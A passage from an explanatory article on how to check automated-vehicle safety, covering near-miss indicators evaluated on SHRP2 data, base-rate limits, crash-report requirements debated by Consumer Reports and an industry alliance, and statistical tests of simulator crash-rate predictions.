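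In-service monitoring extends those tests to the whole fleet. If a car meets an unusual trailer and brakes late, the manufacturer can report the event, fork the recording, add a parameter for trailers and search for related failures. But by then the public has already been exposed to the danger, so near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

Near misses are useful only if they are related to crashes. The European Commission tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a data set of everyday driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports how well two of them distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and TTC scored 0.832. A score of 0.832 means that TTC ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch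 of normal driving 83% of the time.

That connection is not enough to calculate a crash rate. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash. Then only about one flagged stretch in 25,000 contains a crash. Heavier traffic or a different driving style could also change the number of flags without changing the risk.

Crash reports are a more direct check if they include the distance driven. Consumer Reports asked for miles driven with the system active, because a crash count alone cannot show whether a fleet is safe. It also wanted reports to state whether the vehicle had left its ODD, suffered a system failure or received remote assistance. The Alliance worried about too many trivial reports. It objected that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage, and that a minor sensor fault can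 leave an automated car needing a tow.

Published road data, such as the independent study of Waymo described at the start, show that an automated fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers. This answers part of the criticism, because the evidence does not depend on a simulator. But it applies only to Waymo's vehicles on the roads where they drove, and it does not show that any simulator, including Waymo's, can predict the crash rate of a new system.

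To test whether a simulation predicts crash rates accurately, a developer would have to publish a prediction before release. Suppose the simulation predicts one crash per million miles, and the fleet then drives 10 million miles under the conditions the prediction covers. If the prediction were correct, the expected number of crashes would be ten, and the chance of 20 or more would be only about 0.3%. Twenty or more crashes would therefore be strong evidence that the simulation underestimated the crash rate.

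The developer should predict the number of collisions for each type of conflict separately, because errors in different types can cancel out in the total. Suppose the simulation predicts eight rear-end collisions and two cut-in collisions, and the fleet has four rear-end and six cut-in. Both totals are ten, but the cut-in prediction was too low by a factor of three. With separate predictions, the engineers would see this error and know which part of the safety case to examine.
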